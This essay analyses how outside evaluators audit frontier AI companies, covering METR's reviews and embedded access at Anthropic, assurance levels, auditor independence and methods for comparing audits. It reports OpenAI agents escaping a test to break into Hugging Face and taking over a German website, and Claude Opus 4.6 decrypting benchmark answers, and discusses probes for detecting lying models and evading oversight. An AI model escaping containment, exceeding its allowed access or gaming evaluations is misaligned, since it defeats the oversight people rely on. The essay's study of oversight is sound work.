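The other review of the August report was much more limited. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed no conclusions. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* seems to refer to this review when it reports that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

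SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was meanwhile reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Outside reviewers had divided up a 186-page report and examined its parts in very different depth. Dividing the work makes good use of expertise, but METR had planned to assess each company as a whole, and none of these reviews did that.

### Voluntary participation, gaps and changing questions

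These assessments require the company's consent. In the spring, METR drew conclusions about AI companies in general from work with four of them, which did not include xAI or any Chinese developer. A company that expects a bad result can decline, so the companies that take part may well be more careful than the rest.

Companies that do take part still have a good deal of power over the process. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their reviewers, and a Reuters report carried by CNA in October said both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. According to thezvi, Anthropic can also change its policy at any time, including the schedule for risk reports. METR doesn't accept payment for this work, which removes one kind of pressure, but it needs the companies to give it access again.

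Release audits are also voluntary, so that is no reason to prefer them. But companies have more to lose from an assessment that covers their computing records and unreleased models than from tests of a product they are about to sell, and they may be less willing to agree to a second assessment. In October, METR proposed as minimum terms that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, with openness about redactions and limits on access.

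The windows also leave most of the year uncovered. In 2026 METR's two exercises covered 108 days at Anthropic and 29 days at each of the other three companies. In July, between the two windows, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated the break-in separately, in partnership with the companies involved, and published the investigation on 26 August. A fixed schedule therefore needs to allow for unscheduled work. A company that knows the schedule can also put off a risky experiment until the evaluators have gone, although this is harder to hide if they can inspect the company's records from between visits.

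Results can also come late. METR published its finding about the early-warning threshold 113 days after the date of the models it concerned. By then, Anthropic had finished training two newer models, which METR knew as Model 3 and Model 4. Outside confirmation of an early warning is much less useful after almost four months. The delay did less harm here because METR thought the risk from the July models was low and published its assessment of more recent data on the same day.

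METR's two exercises also can't show whether conditions at AI companies improved or worsened between March and October, because METR asked mainly about agents escaping control in the first and about the pace of research in the second. Even reviews that appear to cover the same subject can be hard to compare. Between its February and August reports, Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research and the rules on which dates a report covers. Its rating is also hard to follow. METR quoted the February report as calling the risk from automated research "very low", while the August blog post describes the rating as staying at "low". Anthropic may have revised the February text after METR's review, as METR had expected.

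The obvious remedy is to ask some of the same questions every time. METR now recommends that developers work with it on three subjects: alignment, including what a developer's internal incidents reveal and whether its training might be hiding worse behaviour; control, meaning whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught; and how much AI is accelerating research. The spring exercise covered alignment and control at four companies. The autumn one covered acceleration at Anthropic, the only company METR has examined on all three subjects in these exercises. METR has not yet repeated any of the three at the same depth. In November 2026, its recommendations page listed both exercises as past work and gave no date for another round with several companies.

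## The case for evaluators who stay inside the company

Evaluators who visit twice a year learn about most changes long after they happen. If a company drops a safeguard on a random day between two audits six months apart, the evaluators will return three months later on average, and readers will wait even longer for the report. A resident evaluator (also called an embedded evaluator) could in principle notice the change within days.

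On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. This was the first step in a plan to slow the growth of AI capabilities, and Amodei thought it was key to verifying any promise to slow down. He committed Anthropic to it whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that it was "a great idea, and we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

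Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The company's August risk report shows how much such choices can matter. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but it still found a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. But METR needed only the private report to see this, so the example supports deep access more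 than permanent access.

The argument for keeping evaluators inside the company is stronger for things that companies write up late or not at all. A Reuters report in Prothom Alo describes OpenAI agents that took over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. OpenAI officials kept the incident quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. Resident evaluators might have made it public sooner if staff had told them about it and the evaluators' contract had let them publish.

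Residents could also follow a model through training and see how the company makes decisions about it, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) points out. A visiting evaluator can confirm that a policy exists and inspect records of past decisions, but a resident can see whether staff follow the policy day to day. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, called this checking "at the level of nuts and bolts". Because residents stay, the company also cannot put off a risky experiment until they have left.

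In the example grid of four developers, three settings and four quarters, one resident team could cover all 12 cells for its developer. It would still have to publish findings on a regular schedule and record which checkpoints and safeguards each finding applied to. Otherwise, a later auditor could not tell what had changed between, for example, March and June.

### What METR can see and publish at Anthropic

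Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give a METR team this kind of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that the company encourages staff to do so.

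METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. These terms are much better for METR than its terms for GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI had to approve its text.

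Press accounts list customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture as sensitive, but disagree about how they are handled. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes these categories as grounds for redaction, whereas a later CNA version says METR cannot access any of them. METR can tell readers whether an omission from its report matters only if it has seen the omitted material.

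Architecture is the category of information most likely to matter for safety. For example, a design that let a model do more reasoning without writing it out would weaken any safeguard that relies on reading the chain of thought. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries about leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it, so the decision would stay with Anthropic.

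### Three tiers and a paid evaluator

METR's access is the highest of three levels that Anthropic is developing. The table follows CNA's account.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for narrowly scoped investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge | None |
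| 3 | Close to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

The tiers let a new evaluator start with a small task and gain access later. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after SecureBio's current review of the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. But Anthropic decides who moves up, so an evaluator that wants a higher tier has a reason to avoid displeasing the company.

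The consulting firm Accenture is harder to classify. Anthropic named it as an embedded evaluator on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is leading the work and is to red-team models (attack them to find weaknesses), assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. The September announcement described embedded evaluators in general as having access comparable to an employee's, but in October Anthropic said that its partnerships, apart from the one with METR, were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

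Accenture's independence is also open to question. In its October post, Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is funding Accenture's evaluation work directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic had earlier announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude and that the two companies would form a joint business group to sell services built around it. A firm as large as Accenture can survive without Anthropic, but a harsh verdict on Claude would hurt a product it sells to its own clients.

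Anthropic says that pooled or government money should eventually pay for evaluation, but that neither source exists yet. Meanwhile, it plans to try different arrangements, including pilots that METR and others would pay for themselves, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. Accenture knows how large businesses use AI, while METR's company assessments have concentrated on use inside the developer. Using both evaluators could therefore cover more deployment settings, provided that readers know who paid for which findings.

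### OpenAI and the White House accord

OpenAI was slower to announce details. In October it said it was "actively finalizing contracts with third-party safety assessors" and was committed to embedding them, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC article reposted by Formosa Deportiva. It had just dismissed three employees for what it said were violations of its policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this characterisation.

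Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. But standing access is much less useful if employees think they could be fired for speaking frankly with an evaluator. A company can discourage such conversations without breaking any promise about computers or office space. Private interviews, one of METR's proposed minimum terms, would help.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from late September under which companies are to partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator. A company could presumably meet that commitment with an occasional audit. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles he wanted in legislation.

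### How far the comparison with bank examiners goes

Amodei and Anthropic have compared resident evaluators to the bank examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. A large bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider, and the public suffers if the bank misjudges them. The same is true of a frontier AI company, so the comparison is a good argument for placing evaluators inside one.

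The parallel with bank examiners is a much weaker argument for the arrangement at Anthropic. Bank examiners work for public agencies that have a legal right to inspect a bank, can order it to stop an unsafe practice and can fine it. A bank that dislikes their findings can't send them away. METR, by contrast, is at Anthropic by invitation. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Clubic reports that Anthropic has conceded that the parallel is imperfect.

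If METR found something dangerous, it could do no more on its own than publish its findings. That is still an advantage over bank examiners, whose reports regulators generally keep confidential. Publication could put real pressure on a company preparing to go public, as Anthropic and OpenAI both were that autumn. A company would also look bad if it ended METR's access after a critical report. If it wanted less scrutiny, it would do better to narrow the access gradually, for instance by moving sensitive discussions to meetings the evaluators don't attend, and METR might not notice.

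A law could fix much of this by giving evaluators a right of access and a public body the power to act on their findings. Without such a law, Anthropic has adopted bank supervision's practice of placing examiners inside the company, but not its enforcement powers.

### Six people, close ties and separate agreements

Six evaluators can't read everything a frontier AI company produces. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal reviews, training documents and incident reports. In comments published in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he warns of "sampling error dressed up as assurance". He would still rather have the arrangement than not, and wants the number of evaluators to grow as models become more capable.

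If resident evaluators read a random 5% of internal documents, and signs of a problem appear in fifty documents, they have a 92% chance of seeing at least one, since 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92. With ten such documents the chance is about 40%, and with one it is 5%. A small team can therefore find a widespread bad habit fairly reliably but will probably miss a single bad decision. Real evaluators don't read at random, and a tip from an employee can lead them straight to the one document that matters, which is another reason to worry about whether staff feel free to talk.

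Adding people is hard because METR has about 35 staff. The team at Anthropic took about a sixth of them, and teams of six at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI would take 30.

Gyges also argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would usually have to step aside. Sharing an office with Anthropic's risk team for months will probably create more such ties.

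METR's record is the best evidence that evaluators can criticize a company while wanting access to it. In May, METR published a critical review of Anthropic's February report while hoping for further access. But METR wrote that review as a visitor, and nobody yet knows how its staff will write about people they see every day. The usual remedy is to rotate evaluators, as bank regulators do. The drawback is that a resident evaluator's main advantage is knowing the company well, and each replacement has to learn it again.

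The most serious objection for an audit series is that every company negotiates its own arrangement. Anthropic acknowledged in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. If METR reported three serious incidents at Anthropic and another evaluator reported one at OpenAI, Anthropic might be the riskier company, or its evaluators might have had better access. METR has promised to describe the scope, access and other limits of its work in its report, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV. That would help readers avoid a false comparison, but they would still have no valid way to compare the companies.

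Using the same evaluators at several companies would help more. Anthropic expects frontier developers to work with several evaluators at once, and Accenture is to work with other developers too, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Confidentiality limits the benefit, since Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the resident team's work. METR teams at two rival companies could still ask the same questions and report the answers in the same format if someone set the questions and format before the teams started work.

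## The case for many independent auditors working to shared standards

Brundage and colleagues want a large field of auditors, commercial and nonprofit, who all work to published rules. A company would find it harder to capture many auditors (make them reluctant to criticise it) than to capture one. Common rules would also make separate reports easier to combine.

A broad pool of auditors would bring in more kinds of expertise, and the loss of any one organisation would matter less. A broad pool would also help companies rotate auditors, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests they do, because rotation is only practical if other auditors can take over.

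### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can both report that they found no serious problem after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that every audit state which of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) it has.

| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; reasoning text; a few internal documents | Some, but it depends heavily on the company's word | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
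| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training and test logs; computing records; staff interviews | Moderate, and based mainly on direct evidence | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | The conclusion is very likely true | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
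| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; short-notice inspections of facilities; several independently chosen audit teams | The conclusion holds even if a well-funded company tries to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

The levels differ most in how much the auditor takes on trust. An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that a model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor would also repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the audited model was the one customers were using. This check would address a weakness of release audits, where the tested checkpoint may differ from the released one.

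Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They hoped AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of the year and did not expect the two highest levels before 2027. AAL-4 might be needed to verify a future agreement between the United States and China.

Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. At AAL-1, the 12 audits in the example grid would cost $3.6 million to $7.2 million, and auditing all 48 cells would cost about $14 million to $29 million. METR's recent funding alone would cover all 48 audits at AAL-1, so money is probably not the main obstacle.

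Real audits don't always fit one level. METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic resembled AAL-2 in its length, interviews and use of computing records, but it covered mainly one subject. Accenture's resident evaluators might eventually have the standing access that AAL-3 requires, but they still wouldn't qualify, because the money for an AAL-3 audit can't come from the audited company. Each level combines duration, access, methods and independence, so a report that gives only the level could hide a weakness in one of them.

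### How often to audit and when findings expire

Brundage and colleagues want things that change faster to be audited more often. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a deep assessment once or twice a year may be enough. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger its own review. Software would continuously monitor whatever changes fastest, such as the behaviour of an API or its settings. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, similarly expect that when a company's own staff carry out audits, findings about models will go out of date fastest and findings about governance slowest.

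The auditor would also state when each finding expires, by naming the model version, safeguards and deployment route it depends on and saying which changes would require another look. Suppose an auditor concludes in March that a public app is well protected against misuse as long as a certain filter stays on. If the company loosens the filter in May, the finding is flagged or downgraded until someone reviews it. A finding from the same audit about who can approve a release would still stand.

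Information security and aviation already use versions of this system, but AI companies change their products far more often. There is also no agreement on how large a change must be to invalidate a finding. A strict rule would leave auditors constantly re-examining small updates, while a loose one would let many small changes add up unnoticed.

### What each report has to contain

An expiry rule works only if auditors state in the report what they examined. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites surveys of the field which found that auditors lack shared standards and tools. Several proposals now address this.

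AEF-1, dated December 2025, is a standard and checklist for outside evaluations. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that the research nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. AEF-1 mostly covers the conditions under which evaluators work. Brundage and colleagues say that under the standard, payment can't depend on the results, and evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest and choose their own methods and criteria for success. These rules matter to anyone who later uses the report. If the company picked the tests, for example, a reassuring score might reflect its choice of tests more than the safety of its model.

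*STREAM (ChemBio)* proposes a standard for how developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under the standard, a report should explain what the tests measured, how the developer ran them and how the results affected its decisions. Outsiders can use the same standard to judge whether a report gives enough detail. STREAM covers only one area of risk so far, so an auditor testing hacking skills, for example, would have to adapt it.

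Audit cards, a format Leon Staufer and co-authors proposed in 2025, also record the level and type of access the auditor had, as Goyal, Cen and Ho note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government department ISED asks evaluators to state why they developed a test and which contexts the results apply to.

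These proposals complement one another. Suppose two auditors report that different companies' models gave little help with biology tasks. The details reported under STREAM would show whether the tasks were equally hard. An audit card could show that only one auditor had access to the model without its filters. AEF-1's disclosures could show that one auditor depended financially on the company it audited.

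Some of this information is risky to publish, because a full description of a dangerous test could help someone repeat it. Government institutes also haven't settled how flexible a common template should be, according to UK AISI. A rigid template makes reports easier to compare but may leave no room for an unexpected finding. Some researchers argue that it is too early to set any standards.

### Who pays and who chooses the auditor

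A larger field of auditors could make capture easier if companies choose among them, because a company that dislikes a strict auditor is more likely to find a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms partly to prevent this. But they acknowledge that an auditor may still be lenient in the hope of future work or access, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result.

Financial auditing had many firms and common standards, and it still failed badly at Enron, an American energy company. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, ignored signs of fraud while also earning millions in consulting fees from the company. After this and other scandals, the United States created a public board to oversee auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, with the power to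 withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

They also want auditors to avoid depending on any one client for much of their income. In financial auditing, the usual warning level is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm that audited only the five leading American developers, for equal fees, would get 20% of its fees from each. It would need other clients, or AI auditing would need a higher limit, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. Paying auditors from a pooled fund would avoid the problem, if companies couldn't decide who received the money.

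Auditors also need to be independent of one another. Suppose each of three auditors has a 30% chance of softening a serious finding. If those chances are independent, all three will soften it only 2.7% of the time. If the same pressure acts on all of them, the figure could be close to 30%.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members have many such links to one another and to the industry. For example, one METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce, and the chief executive of Guidelight, another member, used to advise OpenAI. Many members also get money from the same network of donors. A bias towards lenient or harsh findings would therefore affect several auditors at once, so the twelve offer less protection than twelve unconnected organisations would. These ties don't show that anyone softened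 a finding, and donors who worry about catastrophe might prefer harsh findings. Brundage and colleagues have similar ties, since some of them work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would presumably be among the auditors.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman writes that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs at the audited company and pending job offers, and that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A later version could close these gaps fairly easily. It would be much harder to stop evaluators from worrying that they will lose future access if they write a critical report.

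*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, asks each company to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them publish where they disagree. This is a useful answer to shared bias because readers could then see whether a favourable verdict was unanimous.

### Trading access against data and computing power

Companies resist deep access because it exposes trade secrets. Even after the Hugging Face break-in, METR investigated with three researchers, who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved. Goyal and colleagues asked whether auditors could make up for limited access with more data or computing power.

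One study simulated audits with a probe, a small neural network trained to do the auditor's job. The simulations varied how much of the audited model the probe could access, how many queries it could use, and the probe's size, a proxy for computing power. Each combination ran 64 times.

The simplest task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for the larger probes. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small benefit from internal access makes sense because a fairness gap is a property of the model's outputs, so an auditor who can collect enough outputs has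 little need for the internals.

The result was the opposite when the task was to detect a dishonest developer, who sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. Goyal and colleagues measured detection with AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the final prediction scored about 0.5 however much data or computing power they had. Access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, and access to the model's hidden layers, where it does its intermediate processing, added about another 0.11 in total.

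The last task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. When instructed to, the models lied about statements they otherwise judged correctly. These are the average AUROC scores, with the top-left figure calculated from the reported gain.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
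| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as much data almost made up for not seeing inside the model. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. For Mistral, one of the four models, more data could fully replace access to the hidden layers.

So an auditor could reasonably accept more queries instead of deeper access when measuring a fairness gap, and perhaps when looking for familiar kinds of lies. That would be a poor choice if the auditor suspected the company of tampering with the answers. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose of an audit. The assurance levels instead set out one package of access for the whole audit.

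### What small classifiers and open models can tell us

The classifiers in the first two tasks each had 865 parameters, with five inputs and three hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units. The largest probe in the fairness task had 200,000 parameters, more than 200 times as many. No auditor will have a probe that much larger than a frontier model, so the exchange rates from these tasks don't apply to frontier models.

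The manipulation result also has to be adapted to chatbots, because a reader would probably notice if one answered the wrong question. A more realistic trick would be to send the auditor's queries to a safer model than the one customers use. An auditor might detect this by comparing a large sample of outputs with replies from the public product. A model that runs only inside the company would have no public replies to compare, so the auditor would need deeper access.

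The four language models are much closer to frontier systems, and because they are open, researchers could study their hidden layers without a company's permission. But the researchers also knew which replies were lies, whereas an auditor of a new frontier model would have to train a probe on staged lies and hope that it recognised real ones. With full access and the most data, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, in which a model changed its answer under pressure, the probes did no better than guessing for two of the models. More training data often made performance on unfamiliar lies slightly worse. If such a probe found no lies, that would therefore be weak evidence that a model is honest.

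The models also differed in how easy they were to audit. Probes that used only the text of replies averaged 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Two auditors auditing different models could follow the same rules, with the same access and number of queries, and one would still miss more lies than the other. Under shared standards, auditors should therefore report how well their method works on the particular model, for instance by testing it on lies they have planted.

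### Laws and agreements with different schedules

Laws could require companies to follow common rules, but lawmakers have dealt with different parts of the problem.

| Measure | Status | What it provides for |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits to start in 2028 | Annual audits |
| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026 | Standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators |
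| California AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | A registry of evaluators |
| EU AI Act | In force | The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do it, as the need arises |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026 | Audit requirements for frontier AI companies |
| White House accord | Voluntary; signed in September 2026 | Companies work with an outside auditor or evaluator to assess their safety practices |

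One mismatch is that the Commission's power applies to a model, while the accord, as described in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), concerns a company's safety practices. A favourable report on those practices couldn't settle the Commission's questions about one of the company's models, though it might contain useful evidence.

The intervals between audits and between model releases don't match either. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. At that rate, a company would release about three between one annual audit and the next. The Commission could step in at any point, but it has no fixed schedule to guarantee a regular record. The California laws in the table concern who does the auditing. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026),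 an expert group was due to report in November on whether the state should require resident evaluators or define an adequate audit.

Laws could also require an audit after a serious incident, but regulators would first need to hear about the incident. California's SB 53 makes developers report "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face break-in didn't trigger this duty. The agents had escaped from a test, so an audit rule with the same definition would not have required an audit after one of the year's most serious incidents.

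The Commission can appoint its own experts, whereas companies that signed the accord choose their own auditor. California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who backed both of the state's new laws, has pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, which can create a conflict of interest.

If governments accepted one another's auditors, a company could submit the same evidence for several of these purposes. Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, Jefferson Public Radio reports, but they would also need to agree on who is qualified to do them. In June 2026, the European Commission was still asking experts how independent and qualified outside evaluators should be (*Call for participants*, 2026). An evaluator on California's registry can't yet assume that the EU will accept its work.

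## Can results from different audits be put on one scale?

Suppose one company's model solves 73% of the tasks in audit A, and a few months later another company's model solves 71% of the tasks in audit B. Readers can't tell from these percentages alone which model is more capable, because audit B's tasks may have been harder.

Auditors could give every model the same tasks, but this would only work for a while. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out, AI systems master a typical benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) soon after it appears. Researchers then move to a harder one and can't compare its scores with the old ones. Auditors will have to replace their tasks too if an audit series runs for several years.

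Audits can differ in harness, scoring and elicitation as well as in task difficulty. The American and Singaporean institutes' mathematics scores for Llama-3.1 405B were 6.5 points apart until the teams made their methods match. The statistical methods below adjust for task difficulty. Auditors have to deal with the other differences separately, by agreeing on methods in advance or by measuring how much the differences affect scores.

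### Linking two audits through shared tasks

Schools have the same problem when students sit different exams, and item response theory is a common solution. It places the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each task on one scale. In its simplest version, the one-parameter model, the chance of success is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

An AI model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The chance rises to 73% if its ability is one unit above the difficulty and to 88% if it is two units above, and falls to 27% if it is one unit below.

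The predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so the scale has no natural zero. If an auditor added 5 to every ability and every difficulty, the predictions would stay the same. Each auditor therefore has to choose a zero, for example by setting the average difficulty of its own tasks to 0. An ability of 1.0 in audit A and one of 0.9 in audit B are then measured from different zeros.

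Linking means converting results from different audits to one scale. Auditors can link two audits if both include some of the same tasks, called anchors, in unchanged form. Suppose the anchors have a mean difficulty of 0.2 on audit A's scale and −0.5 on audit B's. They look easier in audit B only because the other tasks there are harder. Adding 0.7 to every number in audit B puts both audits on A's scale. The model at 0.9 in audit B is then at 1.6, above the model at 1.0 in audit A.

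| | Model in audit A | Model in audit B |
|---|---|---|
| Ability on its own audit's scale | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Chance of solving a task of average difficulty in its own audit | 73% | 71% |
| Chance of solving an anchor of average difficulty | 69% | 80% |
| Ability on audit A's scale | 1.0 | 1.6 |

When each audit covers only one model, the comparison depends entirely on the anchors, so the auditors need enough of them. With 20 anchors and eight runs of each, the 95% confidence interval for the second model's lead of 0.6 is about 0.1 to 1.1. With five anchors it is about −0.4 to 1.6, so the auditors couldn't tell which model was better. If each audit covers several models, the other tasks help too, because the auditors can use all the models' results to estimate how hard the anchors are compared with those tasks.

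The anchors also have to suit the models. If they were all Python tasks and the second company had trained its model mainly on Python, the link would exaggerate that model's lead in everything else. If a model solves nearly all the anchors, small differences in its score change its place on the scale a lot. A model that solves 99% of them comes out 0.7 units higher than one that solves 98%, a difference as large as the correction in the example.

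METR had a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite. Understanding AI reports that the confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

METR joins sets of tasks differently, by timing skilled people on them. Its original time-horizon study combined three sets, ranging from 66 tasks that take people between 1 and 30 seconds to research problems on which experts get eight hours. Human time measures difficulty independently of any AI model, so an auditor can add new tasks without repeating old ones. But timing people on long tasks is expensive, and the method assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models.

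### How leaked anchors create false progress

The longer auditors reuse a task, the more likely it is to leak. Someone may post it online, or a company may keep the text of an earlier test that ran on its servers. If the task then ends up in a later model's training data, the model will do better on it than its general ability would suggest.

Suppose the second model in the example is no better than the first, so its ability on audit A's scale is also 1.0. It should solve 69% of the anchors. But if seven of the 20 anchors have leaked and it always solves those, it will solve about 16 on average (7 + 13 × 0.69), or 80%. That is the same anchor score as in the table, so the auditors would put the model at 1.6 and report progress that hadn't happened.

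The error arises because the leaked anchors look easy next to audit B's other tasks. The auditors conclude that those other tasks are very hard and add 0.7 to audit B's scale instead of the correct 0.1. This raises the results of every model in audit B, so even a model that had never seen the anchors would score too high.

In this case the auditors could find the problem by looking at each anchor separately. The model would do much better than its predecessor on seven anchors and no better on the other 13, which would be odd if it had improved in general. Without those seven, the estimate would fall back to about 1.0. But if all 20 had leaked, there would be no clean anchors to compare them with.

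Auditors can also investigate whether leaked questions explain a particular score. METR evaluated DeepSeek-V3 in early 2025 and found that leaked questions did not explain the model's result on GPQA, a set of science questions. Checking the training data isn't enough if a model can look up answers during the test. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking, then decrypted the answers.

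### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI uses item response theory to combine public benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Models tested on more than one benchmark link the benchmarks together. If several models all do worse on one benchmark than on another, the first is probably harder. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that, with enough of these links, Epoch can compare two models that have no benchmark in common.

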